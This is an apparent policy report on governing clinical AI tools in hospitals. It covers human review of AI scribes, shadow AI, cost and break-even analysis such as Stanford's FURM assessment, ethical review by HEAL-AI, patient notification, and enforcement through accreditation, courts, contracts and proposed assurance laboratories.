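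Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, from Duke and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC. The commentary names four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A log of signatures is not evidence that any of these conditions has been met. For a scribe, they could mean that clinicians know which errors it tends to make, have time between patients to read the drafts, can refuse to use it, and can correct a note before it reaches anyone else.

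Supporters of human review can reply that they always meant more than a signature. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) supports human involvement in design, governance and learning as well as in clinical decisions. Under that definition, the two sides' positions are much closer than they appear from their slogans.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises a more basic challenge by noting that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that such tests don't reflect the full range of clinical practice. They also don't measure whether a scribe correctly recorded what a patient said. Hospitals should keep the review and measure how well it works, for example by planting known errors in simulated drafts and counting how many of them clinicians find. If clinicians miss many errors, the hospital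 needs a better scribe or more time for review rather than another reminder to read carefully.

### Tools the committee never sees

A committee can't assess a tool it doesn't know about. Staff sometimes use AI without approval, a practice known as shadow AI, and free products make this easy. *Ambient AI Tools*, a teaching page for clinicians, describes a scribe that is free to anyone with a US provider number. A doctor could start using it between appointments without a purchase order, so the hospital might not find out.

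Functions inside existing software are just as easy to miss. According to the same page, athenahealth, which sells health-record software, included a scribe at no extra cost for all customers of its main product in February 2026. Duke's registration rule would cover such a function if it could affect patient care, but someone would have to notice the function before registering it.

Arnett reported that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Some health systems have built their own secure chatbots, which give staff an approved alternative. This is likely to work better than a ban alone, because staff who fear punishment may hide what they use.

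The way hospitals buy approved tools can also create demand for unapproved ones. CHAI's workgroup found that per-user licences leave out part-time clinicians and trainees, who may then turn to a free scribe. It recommends paying for scribes as shared infrastructure. A hospital should also require vendors to list the AI functions in each software release and keep those functions switched off until the committee has reviewed them.

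## Whether a tool pays for itself

An AI tool is financially sustainable if the hospital can cover its full cost for as long as it stays in use. That cost includes the licence, connecting the tool to the health record, monitoring, retraining and the time staff spend acting on the tool's output. The money can come from savings, extra income or a budget set aside for it.

Whether a tool is cost-effective is a separate question from whether it pays for itself. Cost-effectiveness compares a tool's cost with the health it brings to patients or society, regardless of who pays or who saves money. A tool that prevents amputations ten years from now may be excellent value for society, but the savings may go to an insurer or another hospital. Conversely, software that helps a hospital bill for more of its work can pay for itself without making anyone healthier.

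In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) also list economic outcomes separately from clinical ones. They include the total cost of owning a tool and point out that the financial effect of shorter hospital stays depends on how insurers pay the hospital. Their paper is a proposal with no new data.

### How CHAI, HAIP and Duke deal with cost

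The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) addressed money most directly, in its 2023 blueprint. Because many health systems lose money, it recommended that they first work out what a tool would be worth to patients and the organisation. Comparing care with and without the tool would also help a hospital estimate its return on the investment. CHAI wanted hospitals to simulate several days of care with a proposed tool and to complete a checklist of the tasks it would create and who would do them, but the blueprint supplied neither. CHAI's later playbooks cover budgets, and its later checklists have hospitals record a tool's likely effect on costs, though this does not establish whether a hospital can afford the tool.

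Cost comes up at five of HAIP's eight decision points. Interviewees listed funding among what an organisation needs before adopting AI and counted lower costs as one measure of success. They said organisations often abandoned tools that proved too expensive. Some organisations tracked financial results after launch, and interviewees would consider retiring a tool that lost its funding. Kim and colleagues give no method for working out whether a tool is affordable.

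They also report that in 2023, the payment schemes emerging for health care algorithms applied almost exclusively to those that the FDA regulates as devices. A hospital would therefore rarely be paid separately for using a readmission score that falls outside the legal definition of a device, and would have to fund it from savings or its general budget.

Duke Health's Fast Track forms have no item for cost, budget or funding. The only financial documents they mention are plans for commercialising algorithms built at Duke, which concern income. This fits the committee's stated job of upholding Duke Health's standards for patient safety and high-quality care.

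Duke may well consider cost elsewhere. Its full review could cover more than the Fast Track forms do. *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025), a trade publication's summary of an interview with Eric Poon, reports that Duke has a single intake for all technology decisions, with extra oversight for AI. That intake would be an obvious place to examine a budget. But a hospital that copied only the forms would have no financial check.

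HAIP and CHAI both advise hospitals to think about money, but they mainly lack a method for working out whether a tool pays for itself. Neither HAIP's eight decision points nor CHAI's blueprint includes a worked calculation.

### Stanford's FURM assessment

Stanford Health Care's published FURM assessment includes such a calculation. It examines whether an AI tool is fair, useful and reliable, and Stanford requires it for every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) presents financial projections, simulations of usefulness and a process for ethical review as additions to the work of HAIP, CHAI and Duke.

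This criticism of other frameworks comes from people promoting their own, who hoped to offer their services to other hospitals through a national network of assurance laboratories. They are right about the financial projections. Their claim about simulation is weaker, because CHAI's blueprint had already proposed simulation and cited Stanford's software. Stanford's data science team had helped lead the work on the blueprint.

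An assessment has three stages. The first covers whether the tool is worth having and includes the simulation, the financial projection and the ethical review. The second covers how to connect the tool to Stanford's systems and who will own its budget. The third produces plans for a silent trial, a live trial and continued monitoring. Specialists handle each part, with financial analysts responsible for the projection. A committee of senior leaders meets monthly to read the first-stage reports and recommend which tools should get staff, computing and money.

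### Simulating usefulness

Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, says the benefit of any model is "inextricably tied to the workflow in which it operates", according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*. Stanford's simulation software, APLUS, applies this idea by moving simulated patients through each step of care, limiting how many patients staff can see, and giving every final outcome a value.

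The published sample report concerns a model that looks for undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that most often affects the legs and can lead to amputation. A healthy patient has a value of 1. A patient with severe disease has a value of 0.68 with surgery and 0.6 without it, while someone who has surgery but not the disease has a value of 0.7. The analysts then calculated how much of the possible benefit the model would achieve:

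share achieved = (value with the model − value if nobody is treated) / (value with unlimited staff − value if nobody is treated)

In one version of the workflow, nurses reviewed the model's predictions and referred patients to a specialist who could see two a day. The benefit stopped rising once the nurses could follow up about three patients a day. Paying for enough nurses to follow up ten a day would add almost no benefit, however many patients the model flagged.

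In another version, the alert went to the patient's own doctor. The best model did better than flagging everyone only if doctors read more than about 40% of the alerts. When they read fewer, the specialist had room for most of the referrals, so accuracy mattered less.

These results depend on optimistic assumptions. The simulated specialist always chose the best treatment, and the nurses never overlooked a prediction, although Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that real nurses might. Still, a hospital can run this kind of test before signing a contract, and it may find that it needs another specialist more than a better model.

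### Projecting the money

The financial projection covers the year of deployment and the five years after it. Analysts compare the hospital's finances with and without the tool. They count the cost of buying or building it, maintaining it, staffing the new workflow and providing the care that follows. They then raise each assumption by 10% to see how much the result changes.

For the arterial disease model, the result depended most on how many patients stayed with Stanford's clinics, what share of them the model flagged and what share of those flagged had the disease (the positive predictive value). Inflation and the pay of technicians and specialists mattered least. This suggests that the hospital should focus on measuring the positive predictive value in a pilot rather than on refining its salary estimates.

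The sample report projects rising profits on the assumption that the number of eligible patients will grow every year, but its opening summary warns that the number will decline. Stanford removed the dollar figures before publication, so outsiders can't tell how much this contradiction matters.

A more serious problem is that a large share of the profit came from testing patients whom the model had flagged but who did not have the disease. The analysts warned that insurers might object. They also projected that profit would rise as the model flagged more people. A hospital that earns a fee for each test could therefore make money by lowering the alert threshold, while patients and insurers paid for the unnecessary tests. A committee would miss this if it saw only the final profit figure.

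### What happened to the six tools

Callahan and colleagues report first-stage assessments of six tools:

| Tool | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Moved towards use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
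| Screening for a severe type of heart attack | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

Half the tools needed outside support, which fits a remark in 2024 slides from Stanford Health Care that a model's return on investment is "often challenging". The heart attack tool would have helped too few patients to justify its cost. The plan for the cancer tool included hiring full-time nurses to contact about 700 patients a year. Callahan and colleagues thought the tool might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer, because the same nurses could then help more people.

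The reasoning about sepsis is harder to accept. The projected costs of missed cases, such as longer stays, were very high compared with the savings from the cases the tool caught. But a patient the alert misses would usually cost the hospital just as much without the alert. The missed cases should count against the tool only if staff rely on it and stop looking for sepsis themselves.

Callahan and colleagues say a tool doesn't have to pay for itself to go ahead, as long as the hospital budgets for the extra cost. But both tools that advanced were expected to pay for themselves, and none of the three that needed support had advanced. Six cases are too few to show how much weight the leaders gave to money. Still, a billing tool went ahead and a sepsis tool did not, which shows how far financial sustainability can differ from medical need.

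Stanford also made an exception for a tool that used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. The team decided the tool needed no usefulness estimate or financial projection and assessed only its ethics. That looks like a mistake, given the later finding that such drafts saved physicians no time replying. For tools based on language models, Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend measuring how much computing they use, which matters because a vendor may charge for each request.

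### How good the cost evidence is

Callahan and colleagues published projections, but not the actual costs or earnings of the two successful tools. They also cite an estimate, from a 2017 paper by Mark Sendak, Suresh Balu and Kevin Schulman, that connecting a single model to a hospital's workflow costs more than $200,000. That estimate predates most of the products hospitals now buy. Newer software may be cheaper to connect, but higher licence fees may cancel out the saving.

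Computing can cost very little, as it did in Stanford's silent trial of laboratory models, and staff time may matter far more. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for both the price and the hours of staff work its other customers needed.

Only FURM's simulation is available as software. To make the financial projections, another hospital needs detailed records and help from its finance department. A small clinic may have neither, but it can still do a simpler calculation.

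### A break-even example

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year is considering a sepsis alert. All the financial figures here are invented. The alert fires 1,800 times a year, and a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert. That takes 300 hours, or $18,000 at $60 an hour. The licence and upkeep cost $150,000, so the total is $168,000 a year. If each day of intensive care avoided saves $2,000, the hospital breaks even at

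$168,000 / $2,000 = 84 days avoided a year

The answer depends on whether the tool changes what the hospital spends on staff. Suppose $1,200 of the $2,000 pays intensive care staff. If they work the same shifts whether or not the bed is full, the hospital saves only the other $800, which covers drugs, tests and supplies. If ward nurses answer the alerts during shifts they already work, the hospital doesn't spend an extra $18,000 on their pay.

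| Assumption | Yearly cost | Saving per day avoided | Days needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff time counts as money | $168,000 | $2,000 | 84 |
| Ward nurses answer alerts within existing shifts | $150,000 | $2,000 | 75 |
| Intensive care staffing stays the same | $168,000 | $800 | 210 |
| Both staffing costs stay the same | $150,000 | $800 | 188 |

A vendor could make the tool look much better by counting freed time in intensive care as a saving and ignoring the extra work on the wards. A hospital should treat both the same way. Even when the ward nurses' time costs no extra money, the 300 hours are taken from other care.

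If the alert performs as Epic's first model did at Michigan, 231 of the 1,800 alerts are correct. Breaking even at 84 days then requires saving an average of about a third of a day for each correctly flagged patient. But doctors may already have recognised many of these patients. If they had already recognised two-thirds, the alert has to save more than a day for each of the rest, or nearly three days each if breaking even requires 210 days.

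Spreading a $200,000 setup cost over five years adds $40,000 a year, which raises the first break-even figure from 84 days to 104. A hospital with a tenth of the admissions would have only 23 correct alerts a year, but if it paid the same $150,000, it would still need to avoid about 76 days, or more than three for each correctly flagged patient.

False alarms, by contrast, hardly affect the result. Halving the number of alerts would save $9,000 and reduce the break-even point by less than five days. The calculation leaves out the risk that nurses will start ignoring the alerts, so a hospital can't use it to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

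Whether the alert pays for itself also depends on how insurers pay the hospital. If the hospital gets a fixed sum for each stay, it keeps what it saves on intensive care. If it gets $2,400 for each day and spends $2,000, it loses $400 for every day it avoids, unless another patient fills the bed. If the bed stays empty, no number of avoided days would cover the cost of the alert.

Finally, a hospital has to find out whether the alert prevented those days. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that, without a strong study design, distant outcomes such as the total cost of a patient's care are hard to attribute to AI.

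A tool that fails this test may still be worth buying. If the alert avoided only 20 days of intensive care a year, at $2,000 a day, but prevented four deaths, the hospital would lose $128,000 a year, or $32,000 for each death prevented. Many people would consider that money well spent, but someone would have to agree to cover the loss every year.

### Whether a safety committee should judge budgets

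There is a reasonable case for keeping financial questions out of a safety review. Clinicians and statisticians may know little about contracts, and a committee that sees a large projected profit may become less willing to find fault. Hospitals already separate some of these decisions for medical devices. Kim and colleagues describe in-hospital value analysis teams that evaluate clinicians' requests, and outside purchasing groups that negotiate prices. A hospital could send AI tools through the same process and leave its safety committee to judge safety.

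But the two subjects can't be separated completely. If the budget for monitoring runs out, nobody may notice that a sepsis alert has started missing patients. A cancelled licence can force a hospital to withdraw an alert before it has restored the manual checks the alert replaced. The committee also needs to know when a tool's false positives bring in money, because the patients who have unnecessary tests are its concern.

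A sensible division would leave price, profit and the choice between competing projects to the finance department. The safety committee would see the staffing plan and the main assumptions behind the financial projection, and would withhold approval until a named budget owner had committed money for monitoring the tool and withdrawing it safely. Duke could do this by adding one line to the monitoring plan in its forms. Stanford's arrangement is already close, since financial analysts and ethicists write separate parts of the same report and senior leaders decide what to fund.

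## Ethical review before deployment

Ethical review means judging, before a tool reaches patients, whether the hospital should use it for the proposed purpose at all. Reviewers also look for conflicts between the people the tool affects, and decide what the hospital owes its patients, such as an explanation or a chance to refuse.

Other checks cover only some of the ethical questions. A bias test shows whether a tool works equally well for different groups, but a tool that wrongly denied care to the same share of every group would pass. Privacy rules limit who can see a prediction, but a hospital can follow them without telling the patient that the prediction exists. A research ethics board may never see software that a hospital introduces as quality improvement.

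### Ethics in the three frameworks

None of the three frameworks has a separate ethical review. HAIP consulted ethics specialists and advises involving underserved communities early, but none of its eight decision points requires a hospital to make someone responsible for raising ethical objections. CHAI's blueprint includes ethical aims such as fairness and privacy among its seven elements, but has no procedure for settling disagreements about them.

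Duke can require research board approval. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* sets out Duke's evidence criteria, which work well for questions that data can settle, such as whether an alert misses more cases in one group, but less well for deciding whether patients should know about the alert. Most of the evidence on Duke's Fast Track forms concerns performance, workflow and regulation.

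CHAI's later checklists narrow the gap. The planning checklist includes criteria on whether the team has consulted ethical, regulatory and legal experts, whether it has documented the ethical requirements, and whether the tool will need research board approval. Besides the criterion on opting out, it has others on whether patients will have access to documents such as a model card, and whether the team has worked out how to tell them about risks "if need be". The Reporter also records how the tool might affect patients' freedom, agency and rights, ideally with patient advocates present or consulted.

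The stated purpose of the criterion on experts is to make sure the tool meets requirements, which makes ethics a form of compliance. A team that consulted an ethicist and ignored the advice could still answer yes. CHAI's playbooks cover consent and information for patients, but mainly as policies for the whole organisation, so someone still has to decide what those policies mean for a particular tool.

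Callahan and colleagues were right to call Stanford's ethical review a new procedure, although Duke's criteria address some of the same issues. CHAI published its checklists three months later.

### How Stanford's ethics assessment works

The Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI) carries out the ethical part of Stanford's FURM assessment. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anaesthesiologist who studies bioethics, lead the lab. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes a review that a small team without advanced technical skills can finish in 30 days.

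The team first meets the people proposing the tool, to learn how it works and where it would fit into care. It then interviews eight to ten people from three groups: those who built the tool or plan to introduce it, the clinicians who would use it, and current or former patients. A standing patient panel also discusses the tool in a focus group. The team analyses the transcripts for common themes and drafts a report, which the patient panel and a group of AI ethics experts review. The final version goes to the proposers and to the committee of senior leaders that decides whether the tool goes ahead.

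The interviews in the published method cover seven principles. The questions here are condensed from Stanford's examples.

| Principle | Example question |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the tool's performance once it is in use? |
| Equity | Could it raise costs for patients or put some groups at a disadvantage? |
| Traceability | Can outsiders inspect and audit its methods? |
| Reliability | Has anyone tested its safety in a similar setting? |
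| Governance | Can staff detect harm and switch it off? |
| Avoiding harm | Are the assumptions behind its benefits realistic? |
| Autonomy | What, if anything, should patients be told? |

Several of these overlap with the frameworks. A more unusual part is the search for what Stanford calls value collisions, or disagreements between groups about an important choice in the tool's design or use. Suppose the developers of a sepsis alert want it to miss as few cases as possible, nurses want fewer alerts, and patients don't want staff to wake them for blood tests they probably don't need. Developers can use accuracy figures to estimate how many extra tests each threshold would cause, but not to decide how many are acceptable. HEAL-AI therefore asks patients how they would balance false alarms against missed cases.

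The panel has 14 patients, who receive training in AI and meet monthly, according to Stanford Health Policy's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*. After a year, Mello and her co-authors judged that the patients had given useful advice without delaying assessments, and could point out problems in the workflows where Stanford was introducing AI. Two of those co-authors sit on the panel, so the judgement comes from inside the programme. Fourteen trained volunteers can't represent everyone Stanford treats, but consulting them is better than guessing what patients want.

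### What the reviews found

The six assessments that Callahan and colleagues published raised different concerns. The billing tool could increase patients' out-of-pocket costs. The heart attack tool might leave other patients with less access to electrocardiograms. Developers had trained the cancer tool on people who came to the emergency department, so it might direct nurses towards patients who already seek care and away from those who don't.

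One aim of the arterial disease model was to find missed cases among patients who were not white men. Early data suggested that most of the patients it screened would be white. The assessors wanted the design team to work out whether there would be enough non-white patients to detect a benefit or harm to them. The report recommended going ahead to the next stage although this was still unknown.

Stanford's leaders tended to support projects whose ethical problems the hospital could monitor or fix by changing the workflow. That is reasonable if someone does the monitoring. The billing tool moved forward, but Callahan and colleagues don't report whether Stanford then tracked patients' bills. HEAL-AI says its reports sometimes help the organisation refuse a tool, but doesn't give the number of refusals or the share of recommendations that leaders followed. The evidence shows that the process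 can find problems, but there is much weaker evidence that finding them changes what happens to patients.

The sample report on arterial disease also omitted much of the method. Its ethical section relied only on an interview with the design leads, a limitation the assessors acknowledged. HEAL-AI's current process, with three groups and a patient panel, should prevent this.

Interviews can also reveal a practical fault. Char reports in slides that interviews identified no clear use for a proposed tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Stanford had no dedicated response team for the condition, so there was no department to take charge of the tool. A hospital following HAIP's first decision point could have reached the same conclusion.

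HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers sample reports and templates that other hospitals can download. One report concerns software that drafts appeals of insurance denials and predicts whether they will succeed. A hospital could use these predictions to skip appeals it expected to lose, leaving some patients with the bill. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal that conflict of interest.

### What to tell patients

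Notification means telling patients about a tool, while consent means asking their permission to use it. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, by Mello, Char and Xu, cites a survey in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want notice of AI in their care. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, reports that there is still no settled standard for what patients should learn about a tool's role, limits or uneven performance.

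A hospital that runs 50 tools can't usefully hand each patient 50 notices. A general statement may be enough for a sepsis alert that a nurse checks before anyone acts on it. Patients need more than that when a tool records their conversations, because they might speak differently if they knew. Stanford Health Care's *What Is DAX Copilot?* tells patients that they will receive notice before the hospital's AI scribe starts recording.

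*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a notice to patients should describe what the AI does in their care and which decisions it can influence, since "we use AI" explains almost nothing. Offering patients a choice is harder than informing them. If a patient refuses an AI scribe, the doctor can type the note, but a patient who opts out of a risk score may miss a useful warning. The hospital also has to decide whether opting out means hiding the score or never calculating it.

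### A model that predicts death

Some hospitals use AI to estimate which patients are likely to die soon, so that a doctor can talk to them about the care they would want. The review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* describes a model that predicts death within six months and prompts these conversations in cancer clinics.

Suppose such a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom die within the period, and performs equally well for every group the hospital has tested. These accuracy and fairness results are the same however the hospital uses the score, but the consequences for the other 40 patients differ. If the score only prompts a conversation, that conversation may upset some of them and help others. If an intensive care unit uses the score to decide who gets its last bed, some of them could lose treatment that would have saved them.

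Rationing could even make the model look better. If ten of those 40 patients died because staff treated them less actively, 70 of the 100 flagged patients would have died, and the positive predictive value would rise from 60% to 70%. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in palliative care, warns of such self-fulfilling prophecies. It also notes that a mortality model can do well on its purpose, data and implementation even when nobody has decided who acts on an alert or who is responsible for a false one.

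The choice to predict death is also open to challenge. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* points out that death is only a stand-in for the need for palliative care. Someone with a long and painful illness may need that care years before dying, and even a perfectly accurate mortality score would not flag them in time.

Stanford researchers carried out an ethical analysis of a model like this. They found five disagreements among the people involved:

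- how to introduce the prediction into end-of-life care
- who should receive it
- how to weigh benefits against harms
- whether the design team had a duty to act in the interests of patients and clinicians
- whether to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage

The design team responded with three priorities: considering other ways to fit the model into care, making clear that the prediction had been evaluated only for planning conversations, and shielding the research from scrutiny until studies of its effects were complete. The clarification addresses rationing, but it can't stop someone who sees the score from using it for other purposes. *Advancing Tumor Treatment Through Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Modeling* notes, for example, that insurers may use risk calculators to decide who is eligible for treatment. Shielding the research may have protected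 it from premature conclusions, but it also served the team, and patients might reasonably have wanted earlier scrutiny.

A hospital using the three frameworks would address some of these problems. HAIP's advice to define a narrow use would discourage rationing, and so would CHAI's criterion on written guidance about how and when staff should use the output. Duke's form for tools in use would catch an official decision to use the score for intensive care, though probably not a doctor who glances at it before choosing between two patients. None of the three has a set step for asking patients whether they want to know about the score.

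The hospital could tell patients that software helps it choose whom to invite to these conversations, and give the score only to those who ask. It could also hide the score from everyone else outside the team that holds the conversations. Patients may prefer a different arrangement, which is a good reason to consult them before launch.

### A separate review or ethics at every checkpoint

One argument for a separate ethics review is that general principles seldom lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found ethical principles or values in 17 of 19 governance frameworks. But *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 studies that developed hospital AI tools and found that only three discussed responsibility and accountability in depth. If ethics is part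 of every reviewer's job, each may assume that someone else has dealt with it. A separate review gives the job to named people and can include patients, who have no listed representative on Duke's committee.

The opposing view is that ethical choices arise throughout a tool's development. By the time a finished mortality model reaches a reviewer, its developers have already chosen to predict death instead of need. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (Bürger, Amann and colleagues, 2024) describes Embedded Ethics, an approach that often places philosophers in the development team. Char himself has supported review at each stage. *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*, which he wrote with Abràmoff and Feudtner, matches evaluation tasks to every step from conception to implementation.

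Building ethics into each stage puts the ethicist inside the project, where they may have little power when money is at stake. Checkpoints also lead reviewers to favour what they can measure. For example, a reviewer with a table of error rates and a vague worry about rationing will probably spend the meeting on the error rates.

A separate review can be just as weak if it happens only once. It may also lack independence. Stanford Health Care helps to fund the research behind HEAL-AI, and the lab coaches proposers to make the strongest case for their tools, which is hard to reconcile with advising leaders to refuse them. Bürger and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation displays ethical concern without changing what it does. Cost is another obstacle. Stanford had a $1 million award to develop its process, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI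 Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*, and few hospitals could match that.

Hospitals can combine the two approaches. A short separate review makes most sense before the hospital signs a contract, and for tools that could affect serious treatment decisions or that patients would not expect. The hospital should turn the review's conclusions into conditions and test them at later checkpoints. For the mortality model, the conditions would cover who may see the score, what they may use it for and what patients will hear about it. Any new use would need a fresh review. A small clinic could do a basic version by using HEAL-AI's templates and interviewing the vendor, two or three clinicians and a few patients.

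## Who enforces the frameworks, who can follow them and whether they work

Hospitals test, monitor and review AI tools largely by choice. Duke's committee can keep a tool such as a sepsis alert out of Duke's hospitals. HAIP and CHAI have no such power, and hospitals can ignore all their advice without breaking any rule.

### Accreditors, courts and contracts

The framework Duke published in 2022 sorts algorithms by risk, with reviews ranging from "full committee evaluation" to "no further review", Alami and colleagues report. This saves time, but a tool wrongly sorted as low-risk may never reach the full committee. Duke and Mayo vet tools centrally but let each facility decide whether to adopt them, according to Digital Health Insights. That is sensible, because a small hospital in the group may not have enough nurses to respond to an alert that works well at the main site.

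Accreditors, courts and contracts can still give voluntary guidance some force. The most influential accreditor is the Joint Commission. When it announced its partnership with CHAI, it said the two would promote good practice in more than 80% of US health care organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). Their joint guidance, released in September 2025, covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training.

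By December of that year, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements, according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026). The paper describes those requirements as a precondition for billing public and private insurers, so if the guidance were added, a hospital that did not follow it could lose income. Some of the wording would first need to be more precise. The guidance advises hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" and to obtain consent "where and when relevant", and an assessor could hardly fail a hospital on either point unless those terms were defined.

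The guidance may already matter in court. Judges hold doctors and hospitals to a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect judges to consider advice from reputable bodies such as the Joint Commission and CHAI. Suppose a hospital never tested its sepsis alert on its own patients, and a patient sues after the alert fails. The doctor could cite the guidance to argue that checking the alert was the hospital's job, and the hospital would have to explain why it hadn't done so. Courts may expect less of a hospital with few resources, but a small hospital can't know in advance how much less.

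Contracts are the most practical means of enforcement for a single hospital because they don't depend on a regulator or a lawsuit. The joint guidance calls for hospitals to require validation and bias data from vendors, and a vendor that agrees to this in a contract is legally obliged to supply the data.

### The Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission launched a separate certification in June 2026, days after CHAI released the playbooks meant to help hospitals earn it. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported that the programme is voluntary and does not certify individual products. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. An organisation can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it.

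Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used a "tracer", a method the Joint Commission also uses in its hospital surveys, picking a tool from the network's inventory and asking for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data used to evaluate it and the reasoning behind its risk rating. The assessor then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. An emergency nurse said that she and her colleagues treated its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

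This is a better test than reading policies, because a hospital can't pass it with a well-written document that ward staff don't know about. But the result depends on which tools the assessor picks. Suppose a hospital runs five of its 50 tools badly. An assessor who traces one tool at random has a 10% chance of picking a badly run one, and an assessor who traces three has a 28% chance of picking at least one. Choosing high-risk tools instead would improve the odds, but it would not help with unapproved tools, which aren't in the inventory.

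According to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say the certificate works for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. Few clinics will pass if assessors expect the same evidence from all applicants, but if they adjust their expectations to each applicant's means, patients can infer less from the certificate about how carefully a particular hospital has tested its tools.

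Other organisations have launched accreditation programmes for health care AI. URAC, a health care accreditor, gave its first AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August, according to Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*. In December the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that covers governance, deployment and monitoring. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

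The radiology programme covers an area where federal review is already relatively strong, because software that analyses medical images generally counts as a device. The programme could still add useful local checks. Hospitals have less outside help with risk scores that the FDA does not review, so a demanding accreditor would make the most difference there. Competition between accreditors could improve their standards or let applicants choose the easiest one.

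### The plan for assurance laboratories

CHAI's 2023 blueprint also proposed assurance laboratories, because certifying a hospital does not show whether the products it buys are any good. Developers, vendors and health systems would submit their tools and processes to the laboratories, which would evaluate them and issue reports in a standard format. The laboratories would share registries of tools, template legal agreements and "sandboxes" (protected environments for testing software). The blueprint also described privacy-preserving methods that would let a laboratory run a vendor's model on a hospital's records without the vendor handing over the model or the hospital handing over the records. An advisory service would help small and rural providers, so that patients' access to trustworthy AI would not depend on where they lived.

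The economic case for the idea is good. Palmieri and colleagues compare it with medical licensing: a hospital doesn't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, because a state agency has already done much of that work. No such agency exists for AI. Suppose a thorough test of a sepsis model takes 200 hours of staff time, 150 of which would be the same at any hospital. These hours are invented, but 95 organisations were using the second version of Epic's model in August 2025. If each did the whole test, they would spend 19,000 hours between them. If a laboratory did the common part once, the total would be

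150 + (95 × 50) = 4,900 hours

The remaining 50 hours at each site are useful because each site needs its own alert threshold for Epic's second version, and no laboratory could set it without that site's data. Licensing doctors has the same limit, since a hospital still supervises the doctors it hires.

CHAI required the laboratories to be independent. It argued that a laboratory without conflicts of interest could set minimum requirements instead of picking "winners" or "losers". This requirement was hard to reconcile with CHAI's own membership. Google, Microsoft and Optum had taken part in the blueprint, and so had academic centres such as Duke and Stanford, which build models themselves. An academic centre with the data and staff to run a laboratory might have to judge a product that competes with its own. The blueprint also allowed some performance figures to be visible only to certain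 users, at least at first, so other hospitals would have had to trust the laboratory's result without seeing those figures.

The Biden administration was aligned with CHAI's approach, but the Trump administration opposes it, according to Palmieri and colleagues. They describe the concern that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. They cite an October 2025 Politico article headlined "Trump to the health and tech giants: AI is not your 'cartel'". Federal officials publicly attacked CHAI that year, arguing among other things that it would stifle start-ups.

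The worry about start-ups is reasonable. If a laboratory charged $100,000 to test a model, a vendor with 731 hospital customers would pay about $137 per hospital, while a new company with five customers would pay $20,000 per hospital. But start-ups already suffer because every hospital's committee can ask for different evidence. A single report that many hospitals accepted might cost a small company less than dozens of separate reviews. The objection is therefore stronger against one privileged network whose tests large vendors help to write than against shared testing in general.

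CHAI has more than 3,000 member organisations, including start-ups and patient groups, according to Healthcare Dive. CHAI describes its newer guidance as flexible enough for health systems of any size. This helps to answer the charge that it serves only large companies, but it doesn't settle who has the most influence over what CHAI publishes, because membership numbers don't show who writes the drafts or pays for the work.

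Palmieri and colleagues still described the laboratory network as a proposal in December 2025. CHAI's main launches in 2026, the playbooks and the scribe guidance, help hospitals with their own work, and the Joint Commission certifies organisations. None of these gives a hospital an independent assessment of a product. The closest substitute is a group of companies that CHAI calls Governance Platform Partners, which will use the playbooks as a baseline to help health systems check vendors' software, according to *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks* (Pennic, 2026). A hospital that relies on one of these partners should ask whether the partner ran the software on patient data or only checked that the vendor's paperwork was complete.

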